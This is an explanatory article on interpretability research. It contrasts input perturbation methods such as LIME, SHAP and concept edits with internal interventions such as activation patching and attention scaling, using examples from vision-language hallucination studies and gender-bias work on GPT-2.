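# Causal interventions on internal model components compared with input perturbation in interpretability

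## What is changed when a model is tested from outside or from inside?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a neural network gives the outputs it does. In many experiments, researchers change something and check whether the output changes. Input perturbation changes what goes into the network, for instance by rewording a question or covering part of a picture. An internal intervention keeps the input the same and changes a number that the network computes on the way to its answer. Researchers use both to support causal claims, often the same ones, although the two measure different things.

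### An object that is not in the picture

Vision-language models take a picture and a text prompt and write text in response. Sometimes the text mentions an object that is not in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination. In *Who Brings the Frisbee*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a photograph of a boy running across a grass field. InstructBLIP, an open model, wrote a caption that put a frisbee in the boy's hand, although the photograph did not contain one. Huang and colleagues suspected that the grass caused the error, since green fields and frisbees often appear together in training data.

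Pasting a small rabbit into the photograph removed the frisbee from the caption. The frisbee stayed when the photograph was left unchanged and the prompt asked for the foreground first and the background afterwards. One photograph is not enough to show that the picture matters more than the prompt, and on 500 photographs from the COCO collection the prompt change was more effective. The rabbit cut the share of InstructBLIP's captions with an invented object from 58.6% to 40.4%, while the two-step prompt cut it to 27.4%.

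Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, scaled the model's attention weights without changing the picture or the prompt. These weights set how much each part of the input contributes while the model computes the next word. With more weight on the picture, the captions contained fewer invented objects but were also shorter. With more weight on the text, they became longer and less accurate. Some of the improvement from weighting the picture more heavily may come from shorter captions mentioning fewer things.

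Newer models still make this mistake, but less often. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, found an invented object in 37% of the captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much-studied open model, wrote for 400 photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, asked models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, and added a misleading hint to six in ten questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 38% correctly. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, commercial models that now have successors, answered between 85% and 89% correctly.

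### From tokens to an output

All these models contain a transformer, a kind of network that works on tokens. A token is a short piece of text, which enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers). Pictures must also be converted into vectors. In the models Yu and colleagues describe, a vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of feature vectors, and a projector maps these into the space of the word vectors. The language decoder then receives the image tokens in one sequence with the prompt and the text the model has written so far.

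Each position in the row has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, an early layer's contribution can reach a late layer without passing through the computations in between. The additions come from feed-forward blocks, which work on one position at a time, and attention heads, which move information between positions. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

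A head does its work in a few steps. At the position where the next word is due, it computes a query vector, and it compares this with a key vector from every position so far. Each comparison gives a raw score, the attention logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into attention weights: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Every position also supplies a value vector, v, which holds the content that the head can pass on. With weights a1 to an, the head computes

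a1·v1 + a2·v2 + … + an·vn

and, after one more matrix multiplication, adds the result to the residual stream. When the last layer has finished, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, "frisbee" included, and a second softmax makes these scores into probabilities.

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so raising one position's logit lowers the weights of the others. Suppose a head gives two text tokens a logit of 1 each and an image token a logit of 0. The weights are then about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If a researcher raises the image token's logit to 1, all three weights become about 0.33, and the text tokens have less influence even though their logits are unchanged.

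Sandhu and colleagues measure "attention to the picture" by adding up a head's weights on the image tokens, dividing by the sum of its weights on all tokens, and averaging the result over a chosen set of heads. This is an incomplete measure of influence, because a head's output also depends on the value vectors. Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026), in *Focus Matters*, studied attention inside the vision encoder and found that image tokens with little attention could still have a noticeable effect on the result. When they replaced the value vectors of those tokens with the image's average, the models mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the image.

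### The network as a causal model

The study of cause and effect has a standard way to write down a system of this sort. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function of its causes. A neural network has that form already. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2),

where X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of two hidden layers (the numbers each layer computes for that input) and Y is the output. The causal graph is the chain X → H1 → H2 → Y. In the frisbee case X is the photograph with its prompt, and Y is the set of scores for the next word. A real transformer has many more variables and more arrows, since the residual stream carries information past individual heads, but the principle is the same. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right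 Mediator*, a survey of the field, treat a network's computation graph as its full causal graph by definition.

With a fixed input and a fixed intervention, a model gives the same activations and the same output each time. Randomness enters when a researcher samples the inputs or the interventions, and it can also enter when a program draws each word at random from the model's probabilities. Researchers can remove the second source by always taking the most probable word, as Wang and colleagues did for the open models in their test. For the commercial models, which they could reach only through the companies' servers, they ran every question three times and averaged the results in case the servers introduced variation of their own.

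Anyone who has a network's weights can run it twice on the same photograph, changing a single activation in the second run, and can read every other variable in both runs. A doctor cannot observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a drug, and so has to compare groups of patients who differ in other ways too. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast research on networks with research on weather, brains and economies, and conclude that claims about a network's structure can be tested with unusually strict experiments. They add that researchers already know, in one sense, every causal fact about a network, down to each multiplication, but that these facts are no use as an explanation until someone finds variables that people can understand.

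### Setting a value and changing a rule

The do-operator is the notation for acting on a variable from outside. In do(H2 = h), the researcher sets H2 to h, so H1 no longer determines it. *ViD* (2026), a paper on gender bias in vision-language models, describes this as replacing the variable's equation with a constant and removing the arrows that lead into it. Selecting the runs in which H2 happened to equal h is different, because the inputs in those runs all lead to h, and what those inputs have in common might produce the output.

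Geiger and colleagues formally define interventions on a causal model in which every variable V has a mechanism F, a function that computes the value of V from the values of the other variables. A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constant functions, which fix each of those variables at a chosen value. A soft intervention replaces F with another function, which may still depend on other variables. Every hard intervention is an extreme case of a soft one, because the new function can be a constant.

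A Stanford AI Lab blog post on causal abstraction illustrates the difference with a model that adds three numbers in two steps. The model adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. On the input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. If a researcher makes a hard intervention that sets S1 to 9, the value it would have on the input [4, 5, 6], the output becomes 14. Changing the first number from 1 to 2 then leaves the output at 14, because S1 no longer depends on that number.

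*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses doubling a variable as its example of a soft intervention. In the adding machine, this makes S1 twice the sum of the first two numbers, so the first number still affects the output, but under a new rule. The input [1, 3, 5] now gives S1 = 8 and an output of 13, and [2, 3, 5] gives S1 = 10 and an output of 15.

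Scaling an attention weight resembles the doubling. Yu and colleagues' adjustment is a soft intervention, as they say, although their notation, do(A = A*), looks like a hard one. They calculate A* from the attention weights the model has just computed for that picture and prompt, so upstream influences can still pass through the adjustment.

Massidda and colleagues require that a variable's new function depend only on variables that already caused it, a condition that Geiger and colleagues leave out. The correction method of Yu and colleagues does not meet this condition. Their diagram shows attention to the picture and attention to the text as separate variables with no arrow between them, but the method adjusts each according to the ratio between the two. This gives each variable a cause that it does not have in the diagram.

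### Mediators, confounders and the parts of an effect

A mediator is a variable on a causal path from input to output. H1 and H2 are mediators in the chain above, and a single attention head can be a mediator in a transformer. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

In research on hallucination, an object's position in a caption can confound the relationship between attention and errors. Yu and colleagues found that invented objects tend to come with low attention to the picture relative to the text, which suggests that low attention causes the errors. However, *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that real and invented objects receive similar amounts of image attention in the layers where such attention is strongest. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports that attention to the picture declines over the course of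 a caption for both real and invented objects, and that among words at the same position, invented objects often get as much attention as real ones or more. Errors also become more common later in a caption. When Sandhu and colleagues raised the length limit from 64 tokens to 128, the invented share of all objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned rose from 10.7% to 17.9%. A later position can therefore both lower attention and increase errors, so low attention and errors would occur together even if attention had no effect on errors.

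More observation of the same kind would resolve this only slowly, but a researcher can test for causation directly by setting the attention weights. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) defines a model as paying insufficient attention to its picture if raising the weights on the picture improves its performance.

Once a mediator has been chosen, the effect of a change in the input can be divided into indirect and direct effects. Mueller and colleagues define the total effect as the difference in output when the input changes from x to x′ and everything downstream responds. For the indirect effect, the input stays at x and only the mediator takes the value it would have had under x′. For the direct effect, the input changes to x′ while the mediator keeps the value it had under x, so the change reaches the output only through routes around the mediator.

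In the adding machine, changing the input from [1, 3, 5] to [4, 5, 6] raises the output from 9 to 15, a total effect of 6. Changing only S1 raises the output to 14, so the indirect effect through S1 is 5. Holding S1 at 4 while changing the third number to 6 raises the output to 10, so the direct effect is 1, and the two effects add up to the total.

The direct and indirect effects sum to the total because the machine adds. If it instead multiplied S1 by the third number, the output would go from 20 to 54, a total effect of 34. The indirect effect would be 25 (9 × 5 − 20) and the direct effect 4 (4 × 6 − 20), leaving a remainder of 5 that arises only when both factors change together. Transformers compute many products, such as attention weights times value vectors, so we shouldn't expect their direct and indirect effects to sum exactly to the total.

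The equation for the indirect effect in Mueller and colleagues' survey subtracts the output after the intervention from the output before it, but their illustration does the reverse. A positive effect can therefore mean that the intervention raised or lowered the output, depending on the convention.

### The input is a variable too

Input perturbation fits into the same scheme. Giving a network an input is an intervention on X, as the Stanford AI Lab post points out, and deleting a feature of the input means setting that feature to zero. The rabbit in the photograph was a hard intervention on the first variable of the chain. Input tests and internal tests are therefore both causal, and they differ in where they intervene.

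Whether a test changes a network's inputs or its internal components determines which questions it can answer. Geiger and colleagues represent any purely behavioural test as a model with two variables, an input and an output. LIME, one such method, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. It gives the same explanation for two networks that behave alike, however different they are inside, which is what some users want. But if a network adds three numbers without error, changing the inputs can't show whether it starts by adding the first two or the last two, because both procedures always give the same sum.

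An internal test called activation patching can show whether a network that adds three numbers first sums the first two or the last two. An experimenter runs the network on [4, 5, 6], copies the hidden state that seems to hold the intermediate sum, and inserts it into a run on [1, 3, 5]. The output will be 9 + 5 = 14 if the state holds the sum of the first two numbers, or 1 + 11 = 12 if it holds the sum of the last two.

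Changing X can affect H1, H2 and Y, whereas changing H2 can affect only Y. The pasted rabbit altered the image tokens and potentially every attention weight and value vector that depends on them, so a researcher can't tell from the missing frisbee which of these changes caused it. Scaling the attention weights in a chosen layer leaves the image tokens and all earlier layers unchanged, so any effect on the word "frisbee" must start at that layer.

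## What can changing the input show, and what does it leave mixed together?

The rabbit pasted into the photograph was one edit to one picture. Most input perturbation methods make many edits and compare the outputs to score each part of an input, or a property such as colour or gender.

### Deleting parts of the input

The simplest method is to delete one part of the input at a time. A researcher runs a language model on a prompt, records the log-probability of its answer, deletes one sentence from the prompt, and measures the log-probability of the same answer. The drop is that sentence's score. With pictures, the researcher covers one patch at a time. This kind of masking is still a standard baseline for newer methods, as in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026).

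Deleting one part of the input at a time misses parts that duplicate each other. Suppose a prompt mentions twice that a meeting is on Tuesday, and the model answers "Tuesday" with probability 0.9 if at least one mention remains and 0.1 if neither does. Deleting either mention alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both get a score of zero, even though deleting both would lower it to 0.1.

LIME removes several parts of the input at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide text into words and images into patches of similar pixels. They draw random subsets to keep, delete the other words or grey out the other patches, and run the model on each altered input. They weight each run by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered input and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. They then fit a linear model that predicts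 the output from the presence or absence of a small number of parts, and its coefficients are the explanation.

"Why Should I Trust You?" applied input perturbation to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy alone did not reveal this problem.

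The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro. The presence or absence of particular patches can't explain that label. A linear fit also can't express that either of two sentences alone is enough to produce a prediction.

SHAP, another widely used method, deals with duplicates by averaging over the order in which the parts arrive. It uses the Shapley value, which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write as

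φi = Σ [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / [n · C(n−1, |T|)].

Here n is the number of features, T runs over all sets of features that leave out feature i, C(n−1, |T|) is the number of those sets that are the same size as T, and g(T) is the change in output when the model has only the features in T. In the Tuesday example, whichever mention is added first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4. With many features there are too many sets to run, so one version of SHAP estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear model to a sample of them, much as LIME does.

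A model that expects a number for every feature can't run with one missing, so the researcher has to supply a replacement value. Janzing and colleagues show how much the result depends on how that value is chosen. In their example, the model is f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, x1 and x2 are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. If the researcher replaces a missing x1 with values that occur in the data alongside x2 = 1, the replacement is always 1, and x2 gets a Shapley value of 0.25 even though the model never uses it. If the researcher draws x1 from all the data regardless of x2, x1 gets the full 0.5 and x2 gets zero.

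Janzing and colleagues prefer the second way of filling because, like the do-operator, it fixes one input and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes to Aas, Jullum and Løland the objection that this runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) goes further than Janzing and colleagues by also crediting a feature for effects it has by changing other features in the world. For someone who wants to know what the model itself responds to, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because a nonzero score for a feature the model doesn't use is wrong.

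### Changing one concept

Many questions are about concepts, such as colour or gender, that no single word or pixel contains. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where I is an image and E is the average over images. In practice, a researcher makes two versions of each picture, one with the concept and one without, and averages the difference in output.

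Suppose a classifier scores every horizontal bar 1 and every vertical bar 0. Of the 100 horizontal bars, 60 are red and 40 are green. Of the 100 vertical bars, 40 are red and 60 are green. Red bars average 0.6 and green bars 0.4, so colour appears to make a difference of 0.2. But repainting a bar never changes its score, so the causal concept effect of colour is zero.

A classifier that does use colour might score horizontal bars 0.8 if red and 0.6 if green, and vertical bars 0.4 if red and 0.2 if green. Repainting a bar always changes its score by 0.2, which is the causal effect of colour. Red bars average 0.64 and green bars 0.36, so simply comparing these averages gives a difference of 0.28, which overstates the effect.

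Goyal and colleagues trained a real network on bars in these proportions. Repainting had an effect of 0.00, while the simple comparison gave 0.21. TCAV, a method that looks for a concept in the network's activations, gave colour a score of 0.76. Reading a network's internals therefore doesn't make a method causal. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, the network did learn to use colour, and repainting had an effect of 0.58.

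Bars are easy to repaint, but most pictures are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues also trained an image generator to make the edits. On the 99% data, generating both versions of each bar gave an estimated effect of 0.59, close to the true 0.58. Comparing each real picture with a generated counterpart gave only 0.30. Errors in the editing tool can therefore distort the measured effect.

Later image editors can change one region of a photograph. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) edited pictures paired with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is red. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o changed one element of the question, for example "red" to "green". A second tool outlined the object, and a third repainted only that region. Other edits replaced an object or changed the relation between two objects. The researchers checked the edited pictures by hand and threw out about 10%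 because the edit had failed or altered something else.

They kept only cases in which the model answered correctly before the edit and changed its answer afterwards. This suited their purpose of finding where in the model the change takes effect, but it means the collection can't show how often a change of colour alters an answer.

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change a property of an image in small steps. They give an image editor an instruction, such as to darken a dog's fur, and gradually raise the setting that controls how strongly the editor follows it. They run the classifier on every picture in the series and average the size of the slope, |change in output / change in property|. The steps matter because comparing only the first and last pictures can miss an effect. In their hypothetical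 example, a young person's hair turns from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might guess older at grey and younger again at white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde.

They tested the method on classifiers that tell cats from dogs, including two biased ones they had trained on data where fur colour was correlated with species. When the editor darkened a light-furred dog, both biased classifiers changed their answers and the unbiased one did not. The slope score separated them less well on that photograph, at about 0.011 for the biased classifiers and 0.010 for the unbiased one. The gap was clearer when the score was averaged over the test photographs of dark-furred cats, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased classifiers and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

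Penzel and Denzler also used the scores to predict whether an edit to fur colour would change the classification. For the classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs, their score was right 84% of the time, compared with 68% for covering patches, 61% for SHAP and 59% for LIME. The comparison favours their score because they calculate it from the classifier's outputs during the edit itself, whereas the other methods only supply maps of important regions before and after the edit.

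### The case for testing from outside

An input test only requires running the model, so it works on commercial systems whose weights are secret. People can also check an input edit much more easily than a change to a vector of several thousand numbers. For example, anyone can see whether an edit to a photo darkened the dog's fur and left the background alone.

Editing the input leaves the model to compute all its activations in the usual way. Even if the edited input is unnatural, the resulting activations are ones that a single input produces together. An internal intervention may combine values that no input would produce at the same time.

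Perhaps the best argument for input tests is that they answer the question people affected by a model usually have. A rejected job applicant wants to know whether a different detail on the form would have changed the decision, and a regulator looking for discrimination asks the same about thousands of applicants. Knowing which attention heads carry information about gender does not answer either question.

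Penzel and Denzler trained classifiers to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles, using data in which half of the mole pictures contained colourful patches. When they blended such patches into photographs of melanoma, one of the classifiers switched to calling the cancers harmless. A hospital would have enough reason to reject that classifier without knowing anything about its layers.

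### What comes along with a concept

To change only one concept in an input, a researcher has to decide which features belong to that concept. In a job application, gender may show in the name and pronouns, but also in the choice of school or a gap in employment. If the researcher changes only the name, other cues to the original gender remain, but changing everything that tends to differ between men and women also changes qualifications that an employer may have good reason to consider.

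*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that makes this decision explicit. Each of its three tasks (screening CVs, detecting a disease and predicting workplace violence) starts from a structural causal model of the concepts. In the CV model, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o turns a set of concept values into a personal statement, using a template and an author persona. To make the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change gender, use the causal model's equations to update the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same template and persona. The reference effect is the difference in the tested model's output between the two statements.

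This reference includes every consequence of the change. A screening model that did not use names or pronouns could still show an effect of gender, because education and experience also changed. Measuring the effect of gender with qualifications held equal requires a different counterfactual.

Toker and colleagues used the benchmark to score eight explanation methods on five models. The best method searched existing texts for one that had the changed concept and was otherwise as similar as possible to the original. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it ordered pairs of effects correctly 74% of the time. When a language model wrote the counterfactuals by editing the original text, the error was 0.55 and the order was correct 49% of the time, roughly the same as guessing.

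On an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, edits written by language models had done better than searching for similar texts. CEBaB's reference texts are restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one concept. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both edit as little as possible, so CEBaB rewarded edits that resembled human ones. In the new benchmark, the editing model's instructions let it change concepts that depend on the target, but it had to guess how they would change. The poor scores are therefore evidence against using such edits to estimate a concept's full effect, but weaker evidence about whether a careful minimal edit can measure the effect of a name.

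The benchmark's causal graphs are invented and its texts are synthetic, but this matters little because the benchmark is meant to compare explanations of what a model does with the texts it receives.

The same counterfactuals show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. On the CV task, changing an applicant's age shifted GPT-4o's predictions by 0.36, summed over the possible labels, while the equations behind the data implied a shift of 0.91. Changing gender shifted them by 0.21, compared with an implied 0.37. But on the workplace-violence task, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than the equations implied, at 0.72 compared with 0.48. Toker and colleagues suspect that training after the main phase made some models less sensitive to demographic details. The outputs can't confirm this or show what such training changed inside the model.

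### Routes that cancel

A small effect can mean that a model ignores a concept, or that it uses the concept in two ways that offset each other. Imagine a screening model that gives applicants a score of

S = 0.6 + A + B,

where A and B are two quantities computed inside it. Let G be 1 if the applicant has a woman's name and 0 otherwise, with A = −0.2G and B = +0.2G. Changing a man's name to a woman's lowers A by 0.2 and raises B by 0.2, so the score stays at 0.6 and an input test finds no effect. If a researcher changes the name but holds B at 0, the score falls to 0.4. The input test would also find no effect if the two routes were −0.5 and +0.5, or if there were no routes at all.

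The hidden routes make no difference to applicants until something disturbs the balance. If B responds only to English text, a woman's name lowers the score of a French application by 0.2. If the developer later retrains the model and halves B, the name lowers every woman's score by 0.1. Testing the current model on French applications would reveal the first problem, but no test of its outputs would reveal the second in advance.

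Averaging can also hide an effect, but that is easier to fix. If a concept raises the output by 0.3 for half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.3 for the others, the causal concept effect is zero. Checking each input separately reveals the effect without access to the model's internals.

### Do input tests capture only correlations?

Some researchers make the broader criticism that perturbation methods focus on correlations between changes to the input and the model's output. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues make it in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, where they instead weaken or cut connections between neurons in an image classifier and test whether the output changes. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeat the criticism in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. So do Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought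 Reasoning*, although their own method, which they call causal, deletes pieces of text and reruns the model.

Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, argue that nothing can confound the relationship between pixels and output in a test on a single image, because the pixels fully determine the output. They warn, however, that confounding might return if the replacement pixels come from a model trained on data. Penzel and Denzler likewise classify pixel tests as interventions.

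Changing the input can show how the input causally affects a model's output. LIME deletes words at random, so no property of the text can influence both which words are deleted and what the model outputs. LIME then calculates something like a correlation, which measures a causal effect for the same reason it does in a clinical trial that assigns a drug at random. LIME's coefficients can still mislead if the linear model fits badly or the sample is too small.

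Ahmad and colleagues also object that these methods are susceptible to spurious correlations that a model learned in training, but an accurate explanation has to include any spurious cue the model relies on. For example, the word "Posting" influenced the newsgroup classifier even though it has no connection with atheism.

Ahmad and colleagues also rely on input edits to evaluate their method. To check whether an explanation is faithful, they replace the patches it ranks highest with their average colour and measure how far the class probability falls. On four networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, all the methods they compared did about equally well on this test, and theirs was the most stable when they added noise to the pictures. If replacing patches revealed only correlations, the test could not show that any explanation was faithful.

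The criticism does apply to the version of SHAP that gave credit to an unused feature. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) class that version as associational in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*. They accept as causal the version Janzing and colleagues prefer, provided the researcher can run the model and the features do not cause one another.

Researchers can claim more than their edit established. Deleting "she" from a CV measures only the effect of that word in that CV. Other words may still convey gender, so the edit does not measure the effect of gender, nor does it identify which part of the network responded.

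To find that part, Wang and colleagues combined V-SEAM's edited pictures with activation patching. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP on the original and the edited picture, copied activations from the original run into the edited run, and measured how much each copy restored the original answer. Information about objects mattered mostly in layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15.

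They also looked for attention heads that helped or hurt the answers, then amplified the helpful heads and weakened the harmful ones. LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.5%, but they measured this on the same questions they had used to choose the heads. On POPE, a separate set of questions about whether objects are present, the gain was between 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points.

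## How is an internal component set to a chosen value?

Activation patching is the standard way to set an internal component to a chosen value. It became popular through a 2020 study of gender bias. Wang and colleagues used it on their edited pictures.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

That year, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied which parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, carry gender stereotypes from a prompt to the next word. They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. In their example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change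 in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

Researchers measured one neuron's indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the prompt but giving the neuron the value it has when the prompt says "man" instead. They did this for 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions.

One experiment tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. The experiment gave a head the attention weights it has when the sentence ends in "he" instead.

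In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect as changing all of them, and the first six selected were all in layers 4 and 5. The other 134 heads may still matter, because effects in opposite directions could cancel out. For neurons, changing 4% was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and most of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer. A longer version of the paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), added five other models. The findings held less well for the three that fill in blanks instead of continuing a text.

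Researchers have since used the method on much larger models and many other behaviours, such as recalling facts and doing arithmetic. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses it to trace how vision-language models read values off bar charts. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library that applies it to reward models, which score other models' answers. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a web page where people with no research background can patch a model by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. In a trial with 61 non-experts, the researchers detected no difference in learning between their tool and an existing teaching tool.

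### Two inputs and three runs

Activation patching needs two similar inputs that lead to different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should continue with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". They call the first the clean input and the second the corrupted input, although there is nothing wrong with the second sentence. The experiment then takes three runs:

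1. The researcher runs the model on the clean input and saves its activations.
2. The researcher runs it on the corrupted input and records the output.
3. The researcher runs it on the corrupted input again, but replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved value. The model computes everything downstream from there.

A common output measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Suppose it is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.4 in the patched run. The patch has then restored

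(1.4 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.4 / 4.0 = 60%

of the difference. The researcher repeats the third run for every head, or for every layer and token position, and compares the percentages. These need not add up to 100%, and a single one can be negative or exceed 100%.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability may not reveal components that work against that answer. If "Paris" already has a probability near zero in the corrupted run, a harmful patch can hardly lower that probability but can still lower the logit difference.

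Patching at one token position also requires the positions in the two inputs to correspond. This rules out many pairs, since one name can take more tokens than another. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from damaged prompts, excludes from its patching tests every kind of damage that changes the number of tokens.

### Restoring an answer or breaking it

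The three-run procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising instead copies corrupted activations into a clean run, to test whether the component is necessary to keep the answer.

The two can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted inputs are random words.

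Noising the head breaks the answer because the neuron no longer receives "Nobel", but denoising the head doesn't restore the answer because the neuron still lacks "Peace". A researcher who only used denoising would conclude that the head plays no part. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize" because its clean value already reflects both words. A successful patch late in the network therefore doesn't show that the relevant computation happened there.

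The results reverse when either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Suppose two heads can each supply the name "Mary". Noising one changes nothing because the other still supplies the name, but denoising either restores the answer. Real models contain such pairs, including backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual one.

Patching in both directions takes twice as much compute but distinguishes these cases. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies conflicts between what a model sees and what it has learned, does this for each pair of inputs.

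### Zero, an average or another input

A researcher can also replace an activation without a matched second input. Zero ablation sets it to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, sometimes one drawn at random.

Setting a component to its average value is better than setting it to zero for measuring what information it carries, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose a neuron's value is always between 4.8 and 5.2, and later layers use it as a constant. Setting it to zero could badly disrupt the output, even though the neuron carries almost no information about the input. Setting it to its average of 5 would change very little.

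Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off between ablating a component and patching in its value from a matched input. Ablation detects any component that matters to the output, for whatever reason. In a test of whether a model picks "is" or "are", removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may lower the score for "is" in sentences about dogs, but this reveals nothing general about grammar. Patching between "The key" and "The keys" is more precise because it picks out only components that respond to the difference between singular and plural, but it misses components that do the same thing for both inputs.

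The results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the key words with adding random noise to their embeddings, the vectors that enter the network. They tested how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring feed-forward blocks peaked clearly around layer 16, where it was two to five times as large as with swapped words. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words because they suspect that noise puts the model into states it does not normally reach.

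### The choice of inputs decides what a patch can find

Heimersheim and Nanda show that the components patching locates depend on the second input. With "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt, patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates components that represent the language. If the two prompts end in "the city of" and "the country of", patching shows where the model selects which fact about the landmark to retrieve. None of these tests will find a component that does the same thing in both runs, such as one that represents that the answer must be a place.

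*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* keeps the picture the same and changes only the prompt, which tells the model to rely either on the picture or on its prior knowledge. This can locate components that select between the two sources. Components that detect colour the same way under both prompts would not show up, even if they are important. For a similar reason, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of corrupted prompt for multiple-choice questions. One changes the letter of the correct option and the other changes its content.

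This kind of internal intervention includes an input perturbation. The researcher edits the input, records how the edit changes one component, and then applies only that change. If the researcher instead replaces the whole output of a layer at every token position, nothing from the original input remains downstream, so, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the result is the same as changing the input.

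The earlier problem of deciding what belongs to a concept also affects patching, because the inserted value comes from a run on the edited input. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", they changed the gender but also removed the occupation. A neuron that registers medical jobs could also take a different value in the second run, and inserting that value could change the odds of "he". The experiment therefore shows that a neuron helps carry the difference between "nurse" and "man", but not that it represents gender specifically.

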